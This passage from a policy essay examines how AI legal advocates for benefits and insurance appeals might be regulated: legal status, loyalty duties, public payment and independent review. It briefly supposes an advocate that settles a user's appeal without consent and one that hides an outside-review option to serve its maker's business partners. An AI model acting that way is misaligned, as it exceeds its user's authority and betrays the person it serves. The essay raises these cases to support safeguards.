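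England is more permissive. Anyone may give legal advice there, and only certain activities, such as conducting a court case, require authorisation. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts, including by suing. Clients approve each step, the AI may not propose case law, and human solicitors are responsible for its work. In New York, Upsolve's volunteers are still in court over whether they may help people whom creditors have sued.

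The argument for keeping strict rules is that bad advice can make someone lose an appeal, and they may have nobody to hold responsible. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the AI AGENT Act doesn't settle when an agent's actions legally bind its user, or who pays if an agent goes beyond its instructions. Suppose Marta's advocate drops her appeal in exchange for an X-ray without her consent. The insurer could argue that the appeal is over. One rule could prevent this by requiring the person to confirm any settlement before it counts. Another could make the advocate's maker pay when the software misses a deadline.

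### Loyalty

The Senate draft comes close to giving AI agents the duties of a lawyer. An agent would have to:

- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing the user foreseeable harm;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- use the user's data only for the task, and never for advertising;
- keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

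Users could not waive these duties, so a company couldn't remove them in its terms of service. But the duties apply only to agents that deal with the large platforms, so they probably wouldn't cover an advocate that argues with Marta's insurer.

The required records would also miss disloyal omissions, because if an advocate never mentioned an outside review to Marta, its log would contain nothing about one. Lawyers' ethics rules reduce such risks in advance by restricting conflicts of interest. A comparable rule for AI could stop a company from offering advocates against insurers that buy its other products, or at least require it to tell users about those contracts. Swisher argues that people from other disciplines would need to help write and enforce ethics rules and disciplinary procedures for AI lawyers, because the existing ones were written for human lawyers.

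Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, raises the main objection to legal duties of loyalty, which is that nobody can yet reliably check whether an agent has kept them. Records of an agent's actions may not show why it took them. Goodman doesn't think this rules out such duties, because legal requirements can push companies and researchers to develop better audits.

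She also worries about the FTC, which would register agents and enforce the duties. In 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies, which could make the FTC's decisions more political. The risk would be greater if the FTC also registered advocates for benefits claimants, since a government that wanted to cut benefits spending could delay their registration.

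Kapoor and colleagues focus more on changing the market through public computing power, independent models and competition law. They also call for open technical standards. With a common standard for case files, Marta could move her appeal to a different advocate without starting again. But she may never learn that she needs to switch, so competition would work better alongside the audits Goodman wants.

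No jurisdiction appears to impose lawyer-like duties on AI advocates. General consumer law bars companies from lying about their products, but it doesn't usually require a product to put the customer's interests first.

### Who pays, and for what quality

In *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, Jordan proposes an "Agent Power of Attorney" for public services. A user could authorise any agent on an approved list to sign for them, but only for the services the user specifies. The state would pay the agent's maker a fixed fee for each successful application and would offer a public agent from the start. Accountants already do something similar informally when they log in to government tax websites with their clients' passwords.

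The fee would need to change for appeals. Suppose the state pays £30 for each successful appeal, and preparing one costs the company £10. An appeal with an 80 percent chance of success brings in £24 on average, so the company takes it. One with a 25 percent chance brings in £7.50, so the company turns it down, even though one in four of these people would have won. Paying for every appeal would remove this problem but reward companies for filing hopeless ones. The state could instead pay more for successes in types of case that people rarely win.

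Jordan worries most that the approved list would fill up with poor, outdated tools while wealthy people bought better ones elsewhere. The Senate draft allows 180 days to evaluate each registration, long enough for an AI company to replace its model. But a looser approval process might admit fraudulent companies.

Regulators could approve tools faster by testing their results. They could give each new version several hundred closed appeals in which one fact decided the outcome, and approve it if it finds that fact often enough. Swisher expects that AI lawyers would have to pass millions of simulated cases before they could practise. The test cases would have to stay secret and change often, or companies would train their tools to pass them. This method would work better for cases like Marta's, where a record is missing, than for disputes over "undue hardship".

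Sharp and colleagues leave open whether governments should provide an agent themselves or subsidise private ones. They warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard for the state to switch. People with fewer alternatives are likely to depend more on their agents, so a fault or outage in a public agent would hurt them most.

Public provision is politically fragile too. The US tax authority, the IRS, launched a free filing tool, Direct File, in 2024 after years of resistance from tax preparation companies, but did not offer it for the 2026 filing season. A public AI advocate for benefits claimants could meet more resistance, because the state would be paying for challenges to its own decisions. Governments already pay for legal aid and public defenders, though often not generously. No government appears to provide or subsidise AI advocates for appeals.

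### A judge who can reverse the decision

US constitutional law gives some people a hearing when a government agency decides against them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that an agency must offer welfare recipients a hearing before an impartial official before it stops their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court decided that an agency could stop disability benefits without holding a full hearing first. It weighed three things: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

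AI advocates could shift this balance either way. If they help claimants present their cases better, a hearing is more likely to correct a mistake, which strengthens the argument for holding one. If they lead many more people to ask for hearings, the government's costs rise, which weakens that argument.

Landau and colleagues add that a reviewer must be free to consider relevant facts that the software left out. If the law covers medically necessary treatment, the software's checklist can't be the only way to prove necessity. A patient in a government programme who hadn't had physiotherapy could then still argue that the scan was necessary. Landau and colleagues also recommend training the officials who hear appeals to recognise the risks of automated systems. Agencies should treat a high rate of challenges as a sign that the software may be faulty, and be ready to stop using it.

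These constitutional rules bind governments, not private companies such as Marta's insurer. Federal law protects her instead by requiring most private health plans to offer outside review of refusals that involve medical judgment and to accept the reviewer's decision. People rejected by a bank or employer seldom have a similar protection. In the EU, the GDPR's right to human intervention doesn't guarantee them an independent reviewer.

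People usually object to independent review because it is slow and expensive. More appeals would make both problems worse, and governments might respond by charging fees or limiting appeals.

Existing law covers the six requirements very unevenly:

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Does any jurisdiction have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to act | The institution blocks the advocate | Partly. In the western US, an agent working through the user's browser may not count as hacking, but a website's terms can still forbid it |
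| Records and testing | The advocate can't find or prove the error | Records: yes, in the EU and for US health insurance. Rerunning the model: apparently nowhere |
| Legal status and liability | Helping is illegal, or nobody answers for mistakes | Partly. England has authorised an AI-based law firm whose solicitors are responsible for its work |
| Loyalty | The advocate serves its maker or the institution | Apparently nowhere for AI advocates. A US bill would create similar duties, but mainly for online platforms |
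| Public provision and minimum quality | Only people with money get a good advocate | Apparently nowhere |
| Independent judge | A good appeal changes nothing | Yes, for some decisions, such as British benefits and many US health insurance refusals. Rarely for loans or jobs |
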